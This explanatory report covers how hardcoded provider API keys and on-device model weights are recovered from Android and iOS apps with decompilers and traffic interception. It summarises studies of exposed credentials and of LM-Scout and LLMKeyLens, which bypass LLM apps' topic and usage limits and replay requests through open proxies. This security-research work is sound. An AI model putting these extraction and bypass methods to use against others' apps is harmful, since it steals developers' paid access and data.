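# Model weights and provider API keys exposed in mobile AI apps, compared with hardcoded secrets

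## What an app package contains and what decompilation tools recover

Mobile apps use artificial intelligence in two main ways. Some send the user's text, speech or pictures to a company such as OpenAI or Google, whose servers run a large model and return the answer. Others run a smaller model on the phone, called an on-device model. Many do both.

Either way, the developer has something to protect. A company that sells access to its models gives each customer a provider API key, a string of characters sent with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Anyone who has the key can use the service, and the company bills the customer it was issued to. With an on-device model, the valuable part is the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. There are often millions of them, and together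 with the network's structure they make up the model.

A developer can keep the provider key on their own server, called a backend proxy, which adds the key to requests from the app and forwards them to the provider. If the developer instead writes the key into the app's code or files, it becomes a hardcoded secret, and every copy of the app contains it. Hardcoded secrets also occur in apps that don't use AI, and familiar examples include database passwords and keys for cloud storage or payment services.

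### The phone's owner as the possible attacker

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what that person can do. Here the possible attacker is anyone who downloads the app, including the phone's owner, who in everyday talk about phone security is the victim of a thief or a malicious app. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise, that Android's openness lets any actor download an app and inspect its code. It lists large-scale discovery of vulnerabilities, theft of intellectual property and malicious repackaging among the results.

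Each Android app runs in a security sandbox. According to Android Developers' *Application fundamentals*, the operating system gives the app its own user ID and lets only that ID open the app's files, so a game cannot read what a banking app has stored. The sandbox does not keep the package secret, because the developer gives it to every customer, who can copy it to a laptop without installing it. An owner who has taken full control of the phone's operating system can also read the files the app saves after installation.

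### The parts of an APK

An Android app reaches the phone as a single package file called an APK. Developers who publish on Google Play can instead upload an Android App Bundle, from which Google's servers build an APK with only the code and resources that a particular device needs. The APK on one phone may therefore lack files that another phone would receive, so searching one copy does not always cover the whole app.

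The APK is a ZIP archive, the ordinary compressed format that any desktop computer can open. Android Developers' *Reduce your app size* lists its contents:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| AndroidManifest.xml | The app's name, version, access rights and referenced libraries |
| classes.dex | The app's compiled Java or Kotlin code |
| resources.arsc | Compiled resources, including on-screen text and the paths of layouts and images |
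| res/ | Resources outside that compiled file, such as images |
| assets/ | Other files that the developer bundles and the app reads as it needs them |
| lib/ | Native libraries, with a folder for each type of processor |
| META-INF/ | Signature files |

The code in classes.dex is bytecode, which is instructions for Android's virtual machine rather than for a physical processor. *Android App Feature Extraction* (Torka and Albayrak, 2024), a review of research on Android malware and app similarity, describes how a compiler turns the developer's Java into Java bytecode, which a further step converts to Android's own DEX format. People cannot read DEX directly, but it keeps a great deal of the original structure. The file begins with a header, followed by lists of the app's strings, types, fields, methods and classes. Each method's entry points to the method's name in the list of strings. That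 list also holds error messages, dialogue text and any other text the programmer typed, so a key written into the code tends to survive compilation intact.

Native libraries contain machine code for a particular family of processors, usually compiled from C or C++. DEX code calls them through the Java Native Interface. Machine code preserves much less of what the programmer wrote than DEX code does.

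The assets folder is the natural place for a bundled model, and it sometimes holds code as well. Cordova and React Native let developers write apps in JavaScript, and these apps store that JavaScript in assets, according to Appdome's *Structure of an Android App Binary (.apk)*. So an examiner who looks only at the DEX code of a React Native app may see little of what its developer wrote.

Size limits keep large models out of the app package. Google Play caps the compressed download of apps published as bundles at 200 MB, and developers who need more must use its separate delivery services for features and assets. A small image classifier fits within the cap, but a language model with one billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes about 500 MB and must be delivered separately.

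### What Apktool, jadx and Soot produce

Decompilation means turning an app's compiled code back into a form that people can read, and here it also covers unpacking the app's resources. Android Developers' *Analyze your build with the APK Analyzer* describes a viewer in Google's own development software for inspecting the files and DEX contents of a finished APK. Apktool, jadx and Soot each go further in a different way.

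Opening an Android app package as a ZIP archive is not enough to read the app's settings, because the XML files inside are in binary form, as SANS's *Mining Android Secrets Decoding Android App Resources* points out. Apktool converts them back "to nearly original form", according to its developers on JitPack's *Apktool* page, and can rebuild the app after someone has modified it. In a sample run on Kali Linux's *apktool* page, the program loads the resource table, decodes the manifest and the resources, disassembles classes.dex, and then copies the assets and native libraries without decoding them. Disassembly produces smali, a readable notation for DEX instructions, with one file for each class. Smali is faithful but slow to read, since each line is a single small operation.

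The output of jadx is much closer to what the programmer typed. The tool translates DEX bytecode into Java source and, according to Kali Linux's *jadx* page, also decodes the manifest and other resources. Its graphical version offers full text search and can find every place where the code uses a given item. The Java source is a reconstruction without the original comments, and the developers warn on JitPack's *JADX* page that in most cases jadx cannot decompile all of the code. Where it fails, an examiner can read the smali instead.

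Soot is used more for analysing code than for reading it. A research group at McGill University first developed it as an optimisation framework for Java. *The Soot framework for Java program analysis*, a retrospective on the project, describes it as a compiler at its core. Soot converts bytecode to an intermediate representation, a simplified language that suits automatic analysis. Its main intermediate representation is Jimple, in which each statement does one thing to a few named and typed values. An expression that multiplies two numbers and adds a third becomes two statements, with a temporary variable holding the product.

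Soot can use that simplified form to compute a call graph, a map of which methods may call which others, and to trace data flow, the path of a value from where the program creates it to where the program uses it. With a companion tool, FlowDroid, it performs taint analysis, in which the analyst marks certain values as sensitive and the software reports where they may end up. According to Soot's project page, its inputs are Java code, Android bytecode and two intermediate languages, so it can analyse the code that loads a model file but does not unpack the file or read its weights. The project released a redesigned successor, SootUp, in December 2022 but kept maintaining the older version for work that needs robust Android support.

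All three are tools for static analysis, which means examining an app's files without running it. Dynamic analysis means observing the app while it runs, including the network traffic it sends.

### One invented app

Suppose a small developer publishes Fernleaf, an app that identifies a plant from a photograph and answers questions about its care. An on-device model identifies the plant, and a language model on a provider's server answers the questions. The developer has put the provider API key in the Java code, the server's address in the text resources, and the model file in the assets folder, without encrypting or obfuscating anything.

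The API key turns up first, as a quoted string in the Java that jadx produces, probably close to the code that prepares the request. Apktool's smali contains the same string, but the surrounding code is less helpful. Soot can trace the string from where it first appears to the call that sends the request, which can establish that the app uses it as a credential. This is useful when scanning many apps, because a package contains many long random-looking strings, and most of them are harmless.

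The server address is in resources.arsc, which both Apktool and jadx decode. The code refers to the address only by an integer ID, which Android's build tools assign to every resource. An analyst reading the bytecode therefore finds only the ID and has to look it up in the decoded resources to identify the server. An address is seldom a secret in itself, but it becomes a weakness if the server accepts requests from anyone.

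The model file does not need decompiling. Apktool or an ordinary ZIP program can extract it exactly as the developer packaged it. jadx can also display the file's raw bytes, using a viewer for binary assets that was added in version 1.5.0, according to its *Releases* page. Nobody has to read those bytes to use the model, because the file will work in any program that supports its format. The surrounding Java code often shows what image size the model expects and which plant name goes with each output.

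If Fernleaf encrypts its API key, jadx shows the encrypted text and the code that decrypts it, but not the key itself. The key does not stay hidden for long on a running phone, because the app has to decrypt it before sending it. Apktool can also copy an encrypted model file, which is useless on its own, but the weights have to be in usable form somewhere on the phone while the network computes.

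If the developer instead moves the key into a native library, the decompiled Java shows only that a native method exists and where the app calls it. Apktool copies the library unchanged, and Soot's Android analysis covers the bytecode and stops at the call. This hides the key from a casual reader, but a string written in C code ordinarily remains readable text in the compiled library, so hiding it properly requires encryption there too.

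Finally, Fernleaf might fetch the key or the model from a server when it starts. Static analysis of the package can then recover the server's address and the code that makes the request, but not the key or model itself. Dynamic analysis may still capture either one as it arrives. Only a backend proxy keeps the provider key off the phone, and the proxy still needs a way to authenticate requests.

### Why renaming code leaves a key readable

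Obfuscation means rewriting code or data so that it still works but is harder to understand. The most common form in Android apps is the shortening of class, field and method names, which Google's build tool R8 does mainly to make the DEX file smaller. Android Developers' *Enable app optimization with R8* gives the example of a class named com.example.MyActivity that becomes a.b.a.

A name of this kind is an arbitrary label, so a renaming tool can change it throughout the app without affecting how the program behaves. The tool leaves a provider key unchanged because the app has to send the exact characters that the provider has on record. Guardsquare (2023), the company behind the renaming tool ProGuard, gives the example of a method that checks a licence. After renaming, the method's descriptive name is a single letter, but the secret text it compares against is still readable. On the company's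 forum, naveen_rana, in *Will proguard work to obfuscate hardcoded string*, asked whether ProGuard protects such strings. The reply was that it does not, that it is an optimisation tool and not a security tool, and that string encryption comes with the company's paid product, DexGuard.

Developers who obfuscate their apps almost always rename identifiers, but many don't encrypt strings. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) used trained classifiers to detect obfuscation in 548,967 APKs last updated between 2016 and 2023. It classified 56.25% of the apps as obfuscated, with the share rising to about 66% for 2023. Of the obfuscated apps, 99.62% renamed identifiers and 62.76% encrypted strings. So roughly 35% of all the apps used any string encryption, and in the other 65% or so, a key typed into the code would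 probably be readable by anyone with jadx.

Popular apps are obfuscated more often. Among the thousand top-ranked apps in the 2021–2023 data, 92.5% were obfuscated, and 83.68% of the obfuscated apps used string encryption. In the same period, 57.2% of apps from developers with a single app were obfuscated, compared with an average of 62%.

The estimate of 35% is best treated as rough. The classifier for string encryption was right between 79% and 88% of the time, depending on the test set. The method also labels each APK as a whole, so the encryption may be in a library that the developer included, while the developer's own key could sit in plain text. The reported shares are also not fully consistent. ProGuard accounts for 40.92% of the obfuscated apps and cannot alter the order in which code runs, yet 81.04% of obfuscated apps are labelled as altering it, so at least a fifth must carry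 both labels. Niroshan and colleagues say their software may mistake DexGuard for ProGuard, which would explain part of the overlap, but misclassification of the techniques could also contribute.

Encrypting strings delays attackers more than it keeps the strings secret, because the routine that decrypts them ships in the same package. Niroshan and colleagues say that developers must not use obfuscation as a security solution. Language models can now recognise the common obfuscation techniques from smali alone. Ferrari and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models on apps from Google Play and, checking by hand, measured an F1-score of 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Recognising obfuscation falls far short of undoing it, and the models had more trouble with techniques that disguise which method the code calls than with renaming.

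Renaming changes only code, so it does not affect the model in the assets folder. The classifiers' measurements also come only from the DEX files, so an app classified as thoroughly obfuscated may still contain its model as an ordinary file.

### Copying a model and imitating it

"Stealing a model" can refer to two different acts. One is copying the model file, which gives the copier the actual weights. They only have to extract the file and work out how to run it to have a model that gives the same outputs as the original. They can also study the network's internals, for instance to find small changes to a photograph that would make the model misidentify a plant, or continue training it for their own purposes.

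Someone can also imitate a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers, and training a second model to respond in the same way. This does not require the model file, so it can work against a model that never leaves its owner's server. It takes time and computing power, and the result is an approximation. The owner of a server can notice the traffic, charge for it or cut it off, but if the model runs on the device, the owner cannot count the queries.

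Someone who extracts Fernleaf's provider API key can query the provider's language model at the developer's expense, and could in principle train an imitation on its answers, but the key does not give them the provider's weights. The weights of Fernleaf's plant model are in the file, so anyone who copies it can use them without further authorization from a server.

The same tools can recover both an API key and a model from an app package, but the consequences can differ. A developer who learns that a key has leaked can revoke it with the provider that issued it, which immediately disables every copy in every installed app. A copied model can't be revoked this way, though the file may be worth very little if it is an open-weight model that anyone can already download. Despite these differences, security advice can easily treat both as secrets that the developer should not have shipped.

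## Credentials found in ordinary apps

Hardcoded credentials are an old problem in Android apps, and two studies from 2025 measured how many of them still work. *How Far are App Secrets from Being Stolen?* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the most popular free apps in each Google Play category, 14,665 from 2017 to 2020 and another 8,376 from 2021. *Leaky Apps* (Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl, 2025) examined the Android and iOS versions of 10,331 apps, some popular and some picked at random. Schmidt's doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, *Hidden Dangers* (2026), gives the full account.

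### How a scanner recognises a credential

A credential is a short string, usually a few dozen characters long, and many issuers give theirs a distinctive form. Google's API keys, for example, all have the same length and opening characters, so a program can search an unpacked app for strings that match. When the form is less distinctive, the name the programmer gave the string may identify it, because developers tend to give passwords and secret keys descriptive names.

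Wei and colleagues wanted to learn what kinds of secrets apps contain, and searching for known formats would have found only the known kinds. They instead unpacked the apps with Apktool and collected text whose variable name suggested a secret, which produced 1,627,053 lines of code. Only two of the first 100 lines they checked held a secret. They then scored each string, giving more points to varied characters and to fragments that are not English words, and drew 300 strings at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be chosen. They added all 275 strings made up only of digits. Two researchers read the code around each of the 575 strings to see what it was for.

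| What the string was | Number |
|---|---|
| Credential for an outside cloud service | 130 |
| Public key for an outside service, such as analytics or advertising | 127 |
| Encryption key | 25 |
| Credential for the developer's own server | 24 |
| Credential for a cloud service that has since been abandoned | 21 |
| Not a secret | 188 |
| Undecided | 60 |

Wei and colleagues count the first five rows as app secrets, a total of 327, or 57% of the sample. This count is generous because it includes 127 public keys that service providers intend to ship inside apps and 21 credentials for abandoned services that no longer give access to anything. Without them, 179 strings remain that a developer had reason to hide. Many of the 130 cloud credentials are only one part of a set, such as an ID that works together with a secret. The sample held 98 of these partial credentials, and in 53 cases the rest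 of the set was in the same app. The paper gives a margin of error of about 4%, but that assumes a random sample, and this one deliberately favoured likely secrets. The sample is therefore better evidence of which kinds of credential developers leave in apps than of how common each kind is.

Schmidt instead searched for known credential formats, mainly with TruffleHog, a scanner that looks for credentials in source code, plus a few extra rules from a similar program. The search covered every file in each app, the readable text inside compiled files and, for Android, the Java code that jadx reconstructs. Apple encrypts the compiled code of iOS apps, so the team first decrypted it on a jailbroken iPhone.

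The scan produced 26,380 candidates. When one rule matched 15 or more strings in a single file, Schmidt discarded those matches, since such clusters are usually hash values that happen to fit the rule's pattern. This left 10,164 candidates.

### Testing a credential with its issuer

A string in the format of a credential may be an example copied from documentation, a credential its owner has already cancelled, or a coincidence. The issuer's server can confirm whether the string is a working credential, because it must accept or refuse every request that carries one.

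Wei and colleagues used this test in a second, automated study of all 23,041 apps. They searched for credentials to seven services: Google Maps, Google Translation, Google Cloud Vision, YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and Firebase Cloud Messaging, which sends push notifications to phones. They tried each candidate in a request to its service and counted it as exploitable only if the server reported success. They found 3,711 distinct working credentials in 4,020 apps.

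Schmidt tested candidates of 258 types with one request for each, chose requests that changed nothing on the server, and kept only the status code and any error message. Of the 10,164 candidates, 416 worked, for 65 different services. The other 96% failed, so counting every matching string would have overstated the number of working credentials about 24 times. Candidates with distinctive formats were valid more often. All three tokens for Squareup, a payment service, were valid, and they share a fixed prefix, whereas none of the 46 tokens for Docker Hub, a library of packaged server software, was valid.

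A success code shows that a credential is live, but not how much its holder can do. Wei and colleagues stopped once Twitter or Facebook had accepted a credential, because checking whether it allowed posting would have meant posting something. Some live credentials also fail the test. Google lets developers tie a key to one app's signature, and the server then refuses requests from anywhere else. Schmidt found nine tokens for GitLab, a code-hosting service, and none worked, possibly because they belonged to companies that run their own private copy of GitLab.

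### What the working credentials opened

Google Maps keys made up 2,080 of the 3,711 credentials that Wei and colleagues confirmed. A leaked Maps key usually costs the developer money. For example, Google charged $7 per thousand requests to one of its street-image services. If the developer has set a limit on requests, a stranger can use it up, and the map in the app stops working. Other credentials put the app's users at more direct risk. An attacker with one of the 223 push-notification keys could send any message to the app's users. In the earlier sample, one app with over a million downloads contained everything needed to view, replace or delete the images and videos it stored with a hosting company.

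Some credentials appeared in many apps. One Google Maps key was in 53 apps because all of them used a library from the same online app-building service. Another credential was in 40 apps from a single company.

The 416 credentials Schmidt found were more varied. The largest group listed in the thesis was 58 credentials for Amazon's cloud services, followed by 53 Slack webhooks, addresses that let the holder post messages into a company's chat channel. Fourteen were for OpenAI. The most serious were 13 Git credentials, which open the repositories where developers store source code. Together they gave access to 218 public repositories and 2,440 private ones. One token opened 1,140 of the private repositories, and another opened six that belonged to a bank.

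An app does not need its developer's Git credentials when it runs. Schmidt traced most of the exposed ones to leftover code for starting automated builds and to files listing the project's outside libraries. Someone with such a token may be able to copy a company's unpublished code or add malicious code to it, which could do far more damage than running up a large bill on an exposed map key.

About two thirds of the 416 credentials were in compiled code and 50 were in JavaScript files. Eleven, all on iOS, were in files that probably should not have been in the app, such as build scripts. Working credentials appeared in 2.83% of iOS apps and 1.94% of Android apps. Schmidt suggests that Android apps have had more outside scrutiny because they are easier to obtain, and that Apple's encryption may confuse developers about which files it covers. One developer who replied to a report was surprised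 that Apple had not protected files the developer had packaged by accident.

The affected apps were not obscure. Half of them had at least a million installations on Android, and two had more than a billion.

### Secrets that known formats miss

A scanner that depends on known formats needs a new rule for every new service. *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (Alecci, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find secrets without such rules. It measured its tool, SecretLoc, against a benchmark from *Automatically Detecting Checked-In Secrets in Android Apps* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2024), which ran three kinds of detector on 5,135 apps. One matched formats, one traced strings to the cloud services that the code calls, and one used machine learning. Together they found 2,142 confirmed secrets in 2,115 of the apps.

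SecretLoc searches an app for secrets in two passes. In the first pass, Apktool extracts the app's text resources, Soot extracts the fixed strings in its code, and OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini model picks out likely secrets from both. In the second pass, the model receives each candidate with its surrounding context, which for a string in the code is the whole class containing it, and either names the type of credential or rejects the candidate. The process takes about 43 seconds and costs less than one cent per app.

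The surrounding code matters for telling secrets from other strings. When Wei and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 strings without context, 30 of them real secrets, it labelled 48 as secrets. But when Alecci and colleagues supplied the context from the start for 96 apps, the cost rose to 79 cents per app and the tool found only two more secrets.

SecretLoc found 93% of the secrets in the benchmark and 4,828 that the earlier detectors had missed. Five of these were OpenAI keys. The format-based detector had no rule for OpenAI's keys, and the string-tracing detector did not cover the functions that apps use to call OpenAI. SecretLoc also found eight Google keys that developers had stored in Base64, a standard encoding that changes how text looks but that anyone can reverse.

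Alecci and colleagues checked the new finds by comparing them with known formats and reading the code around a sample, but did not test whether the issuers would accept them. Of 94 finds sampled at random, 76 were real secrets. The others were mostly public or test keys, or harmless strings that the model had misclassified because of a variable name. Nearly all the finds that matched a known format were Google credentials, for which format rules already existed, so new types of key explain only a small part of the gap.

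The three studies therefore give very different answers to the question of how many Android apps expose a secret:

| Study | Android apps | Share with a finding | What counted as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 23,041 | 17.4% | One of seven services accepted the credential |
| Schmidt | 10,331 | 1.9% | The issuer accepted the credential, for any of 258 types |
| Alecci and colleagues | 5,000 | 42.5% | A language model judged the string to be a secret |

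The 5,000 apps in the last row are a separate set, newly collected from Google Play. The gap between the first two rows probably comes from Google keys. Wei and colleagues found more working keys for Google Maps alone than Schmidt found for all services combined, so the two studies' rules must have treated such keys differently. Wei's figure also counts some apps more than once, since at least 378 apps appear in the data for several years. Schmidt's 1.9% is a minimum for the types of credential that study covered. The scan missed credentials that an app encrypts or downloads after it starts, and it ignored those without a recognisable format.

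### Removing a credential without revoking it

Revoking a credential disables every copy, including any the developer doesn't know about, because the issuer checks the credential with every request. Revocation does not remove earlier charges, which stay on the account unless the provider refunds them, or recover data that someone has already copied.

Deleting the credential from the next version of the app leaves it exposed in older versions. People who have not updated still have it, as does anyone who kept the old package. Several websites and at least one research archive also offer old versions for download.

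Both studies found many credentials that developers had deleted from their apps but not revoked. Wei and colleagues followed 378 apps through all five years of their data and found 310 working credentials in them. Of these, 98 (31.6%) were missing from the 2021 versions, including 20 that had last appeared in 2017. Schmidt downloaded the 2023 apps again in October 2024 and found that 95 of the 317 working credentials from 2023 (30%) were missing from the newer versions. One was an Amazon cloud credential in a messaging app with over a billion installations.

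The two percentages are close, but neither measures how often developers forget to revoke credentials, because both studies counted only credentials that still worked when tested. Keys that developers had both removed and revoked failed the test and were not counted. The figures do show that deletion without revocation is common, including at large companies.

Schmidt suggests that one reason developers leave exposed credentials active is that revoking a credential breaks every older version of the app that still uses it. To avoid this, a developer has to release a version that works without the old credential, wait until most people have installed it, and only then revoke the credential. This is harder when several apps share a credential. The company that used one credential in 40 apps would have to move the users of all 40 to new versions before it could safely revoke it.

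Wei and colleagues sent 16 reports of exposed credentials to the developers of very popular apps. Three developers fixed the problem, and three said they would tolerate it. One of those three was monitoring the key for fraud, another could get refunds from the provider, and the third had found no economical way to protect the key. Tolerating a leak may be reasonable for a map key with a spending limit, but it would make little sense for a token that gives access to private source code.

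### What hardware-backed key storage can protect

Android's Keystore can hold keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the phone's operating system cannot read. Some phones also have a secure element, a separate chip with its own memory and processor. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) studied how apps use both.

The Keystore protects a key by creating it in hardware and never releasing it. An app sends in the data it wants to encrypt or sign and gets the result back. With ordinary software storage, the key appears in the phone's memory whenever the app uses it, and an attacker who controls the operating system can copy it from there. With the Keystore, the same attacker cannot copy the key but can still use it through the hardware for as long as they control the phone.

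The Android Keystore suits keys that are used on only one phone. Wei and colleagues found an app with over 10 million downloads that encrypted its users' saved names and passwords with a key written into its code. Every copy had the same key, so anyone who unpacked the app could decrypt the data taken from any user's phone. If each phone had created its own key in the Keystore, unpacking the app would not have revealed that key.

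The Keystore cannot fully protect a provider API key. The developer puts the key in the app package, so an attacker can read it there without touching the Keystore. The app also has to send the key itself with each request, so the Keystore can keep it encrypted only between uses, and the phone's owner can read it when the app decrypts it.

Android Developers' *Hardcoded Cryptographic Secrets* recommends the Keystore for an app's own encryption keys but notes that this advice does not cover protecting API keys. For those, Android Developers' *Insecure API usage* recommends either a backend proxy or short-lived tokens, which typically expire after an hour. An expiring token limits the damage from a leak even if nobody notices the leak. Storing the token under the Keystore's protection also helps somewhat, because it belongs to one user's session and no other copy of the app contains it.

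Many apps don't use the Android Keystore even where it would help. Blessing and colleagues collected 490,119 apps with at least 10,000 downloads and searched their code for references to the Keystore. Among apps whose developers said they collect sensitive data, 56.3% had no such references, and about 5% referred to the secure element. Where the researchers could tell who wrote the code that created a key, it came from an outside library 94.7% of the time, so many developers may not know that their app uses the Keystore. Speed is rarely a good reason to avoid the trusted execution environment (TEE). On a Pixel 8, the TEE encrypted a tenth of a megabyte in 0.08 seconds, and a credential is thousands of times smaller than that.

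## Language-model credentials in Android and iOS apps

Schmidt's general scan of apps found only 14 working OpenAI keys, probably because most of the apps did not use a language model. Two other studies looked only at apps that appeared to use one. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) studied Android apps by decompiling them and monitoring their network traffic. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied iOS apps using only their network traffic.

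### Direct access and backend proxies

An app can reach a provider's model directly or through a backend proxy. With direct access, the app sends the user's question and the developer's key to the provider. The developer doesn't have to run a server, but every phone must hold the key, at least during the request. With a proxy, the key stays on the developer's server.

Direct access is common in small projects. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (Hau, Hassan and Zhou, 2025) covers 149 open-source Android apps that use language models, of which 132 relied on calls to a vendor's API. Of these, 87 made web requests in their own code and 45 used a ready-made library. Only five apps used a model on a back-end server. Of the 149 apps, 101 had a single contributor, so the sample is not typical of the app stores. Some apps also ask users to supply their own keys, so the developer has no key to leak.

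A proxy can limit how the provider key is used as well as hide it. Suppose Fernleaf, the invented plant app, uses one. The phone sends the user's question with a token, a string that Fernleaf's server issued to the user earlier, perhaps at login. The server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that the user has not used up the day's allowance. It then adds the provider key, a maximum answer length, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model, in this case to answer only questions about plants. The server forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer to the phone.

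Many apps use a JSON Web Token (JWT) for this purpose. A JWT contains information such as who issued it and when it expires, and its digital signature lets the server detect any change. Android Developers suggests signed tokens like these even for apps without a user login. The phone's owner can capture a token as easily as a provider key, but the token works only with Fernleaf's server, for one user and for a limited time, if the server enforces those limits.

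A server that leaves out one of the checks can be expensive to run. If Fernleaf's server does not require a token, anyone who learns its address can use the model at the developer's expense. If it gives every anonymous visitor a free allowance without limiting how many one person can claim, that person can keep using the model for free. If the phone counts the questions or supplies the system prompt, its owner can change the count or the prompt.

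### Provider keys in Android apps

Ibrahim and colleagues first examined 181 Android apps by hand. They looked for limits developers had placed on the model, such as a cap on free questions or a ban on certain topics, and tested whether an outsider could get around them. They got around at least one limit in 127 apps (70%).

That figure covers much more than credentials. A travel assistant that gave out a brownie recipe counted as a failure, for example. Only 11 of the 181 apps (6%) exposed credentials for a provider's server, and all 11 called the provider directly. Many of the other failures came from limits enforced on the phone rather than on the server. Of the 68 apps that capped the length of a question, 63 did so only in the text box. The servers behind two apps kept answering questions after the apps had left Google Play.

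The team then built LM-Scout, a tool that does a similar job automatically, and ran it on 2,950 apps. Each app had more than 1,000 downloads and an update in the previous four months, and a trained classifier had judged from its store description that it might use a language model. LM-Scout starts with static analysis. It decompiles the app with jadx, searches for the addresses of ten known providers and for strings in their key formats, and tries any key it finds.

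If no key works, LM-Scout turns to dynamic analysis. A model that can interpret screenshots operates the app until it reaches the chat screen, then enters a question with a known answer. LM-Scout records the traffic, works out how the app identifies itself to the server, and has GPT-4 write a program that makes the same request without the app. The attempt succeeds if the program gets the right answer.

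LM-Scout succeeded with 120 apps, in three ways:

| How the tool reached the model | Apps |
|---|---|
| Provider key hardcoded in the app | 65 |
| Provider key visible only in the app's traffic | 13 |
| Weak token scheme on the way to the model | 42 |

Of the 120 apps, 78 exposed a provider key, and 65 of those had it hardcoded. The paper elsewhere attributes 61 apps to dynamic analysis, but only 55 is consistent with the total of 120 and the itemised results.

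The scan of the apps' files missed the 13 keys that appeared only in traffic, since it cannot find a key that an app disguises or downloads while running. A developer whose app downloads its key already has a server that sends the key to every phone. Routing the model requests through that server instead would have kept the key private.

In the remaining 42 apps, LM-Scout obtained tokens that each allowed a limited number of free questions, and it could get a new token when the allowance ran out, so it did not need a provider key. Thirty of these apps used their own token schemes, and 12 used standard services for Android, mostly Google's Identity Toolkit. Replacing the provider key would not fix this problem, because the apps' servers need a reliable way to tell one user from another.

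The 120 apps are 4% of the 2,950 scanned, but this is a poor estimate of how many apps with language models are insecure. The classifier worked from descriptions, so some of the scanned apps probably had no language model. LM-Scout also often failed to find the chat screen. When the researchers did that step by hand for 40 apps, the tool gained access to 18 (45%). They don't explain how they chose the 40, so 45% is not a reliable rate either, but the result suggests that the tool missed many vulnerable apps.

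### Sample code and documentation as a cause

Of the 65 hardcoded keys, 27 were for OpenAI, 22 for Tappa, 11 for Google's MakerSuite and two for Anthropic. Tappa makes a software development kit for phone keyboards that includes access to a language model.

All 22 keyboard apps that used Tappa's SDK had its key in their code. Ibrahim and colleagues found that developers often followed the company's sample code, which put the key in the app, and did not know that the key also gave access to the language model. They describe this as common when an SDK bundles a language model with other services. One key covers all the services, and many of them need little protection, so developers don't treat the key as sensitive.

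A third of the hardcoded keys in the study therefore trace back to one vendor's product. These keys are weak evidence that 22 developers were independently careless, since the developers all seem to have made the same mistake for the same reason. The pattern suggests that a vendor can prevent many leaks by correcting a single example.

The two apps with Anthropic keys had a related problem. Anthropic offered no Android SDK, so developers used its Java SDK, since Android apps can also use Java. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Java SDK's documentation told developers to write the key into their code and offered no safer method. A key in server code stays with the company, but a key in a mobile app's code goes to every user who installs the app.

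Advice written for servers can mislead app developers in other ways. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends keeping the key in an environment variable, a value the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This works well on a server and keeps the key out of the source code. But if a developer's build tools copy that value into a mobile app, the finished package contains the key.

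Some developers felt they had little choice. One told Ibrahim and colleagues that their app used a language-model integration from Firebase, Google's set of backend services for apps, and that they could not change how it behaved. The iOS study's lead author, an undergraduate at Wake Forest University, put more of the blame on haste. *Developers beware* (Roberts, 2026) reports that he thinks developers add AI to make their apps look fascinating and "don't have security in mind". The two explanations are compatible, since a developer in a hurry is more likely to copy an example without checking whether it was meant for a phone.

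### Keys, open proxies and tokens in iOS apps

Gao and colleagues built LLMKeyLens, a tool that reads an app's traffic as it runs, so they did not have to decrypt iOS apps on a jailbroken phone as Schmidt did. The tool can detect a key however the app has stored or disguised it, as long as the app sends the key during the test.

The team used keywords related to language models to find 5,619 apps through Apple's search service, then drew a sample of 1,092. Six students tried each app on their own iPhones and kept 444 with a language-model feature they could use. The largest group they excluded, 318 apps, had a barrier to entry, such as requiring a payment, an invitation or the user's own API key. The results therefore apply mainly to apps that let a new user try the model for free.

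A tester installed a certificate on the phone to make it trust a computer on the same network, which decrypted and recorded the phone's traffic. For each app, the tester asked the model a prepared question. LLMKeyLens found the request containing the question and checked it for credentials. It then resent the request once from the computer, with a harmless message in place of the original. If the server returned a proper answer, the team counted the app as exposed.

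By this test, 282 of the 444 apps (64%) were exposed. The team rated the access that each one gave as full or limited:

| What the request contained | Apps | Share of the 282 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| An access token, usually for the developer's server | 136 | 48% | Limited |
| No credential at all | 92 | 33% | Full |
| A provider API key | 54 | 19% | Full |

The 146 fully exploitable apps are the last two rows, and they make up 33% of all the apps tested.

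The first row is much weaker evidence of a flaw. The token came from the tester's own phone and identified the tester. Even a well-built proxy would normally accept it until it expired, because the second request looks like another question from the same user. LLMKeyLens sent only one such request per app, so the test could not show whether the server enforced a daily limit. A token becomes a problem when it lasts too long or when anyone can keep getting new ones, as with the 42 Android apps.

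The team's pilot study, *Your Key is Mine* (Gao, Wang and Zhang), found leaks in 52 (26%) of 203 iOS apps that used language models. In 34 of them the model was open to anyone, and the other 18 sent an embedded provider key. The larger study's figure was 64%, but most of the difference comes from counting tokens as leaks, which the pilot did not do. Without tokens, the larger study's figure would be 33%.

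Of the 54 provider keys, 42 were for OpenAI and seven for Google's Gemini. Anyone who read a request containing one of these keys could use the provider's models on the developer's account. In 28 of the 54 apps, the same request contained the system prompt, because the provider's API takes the key and the instructions together. If an app adds little to the provider's model beyond its instructions, the prompt may be a large part of what the developer created. A proxy that adds the key and the prompt on the server keeps both private.

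The developers of the 92 apps without any credential had moved the provider key to a proxy server, as security advice recommends, but the server answered anyone who contacted it. In one small chat app, the request set the OpenAI model, the system prompt and the maximum answer length, and the server returned an answer billed to the developer's account. The team found 355 apps that used a proxy, so at least a quarter of the proxies were open in this way.

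Gao and colleagues rate open proxies and exposed provider keys as equally exploitable. A key gives access to every service its permissions allow, while an open proxy gives access only to what the developer's server passes on. This difference may not matter to someone who wants free use of a language model.

Most of the exposed apps were obscure. Half had 16 or fewer ratings on the App Store. But 15% had more than a thousand, and the most popular had over 2.3 million.

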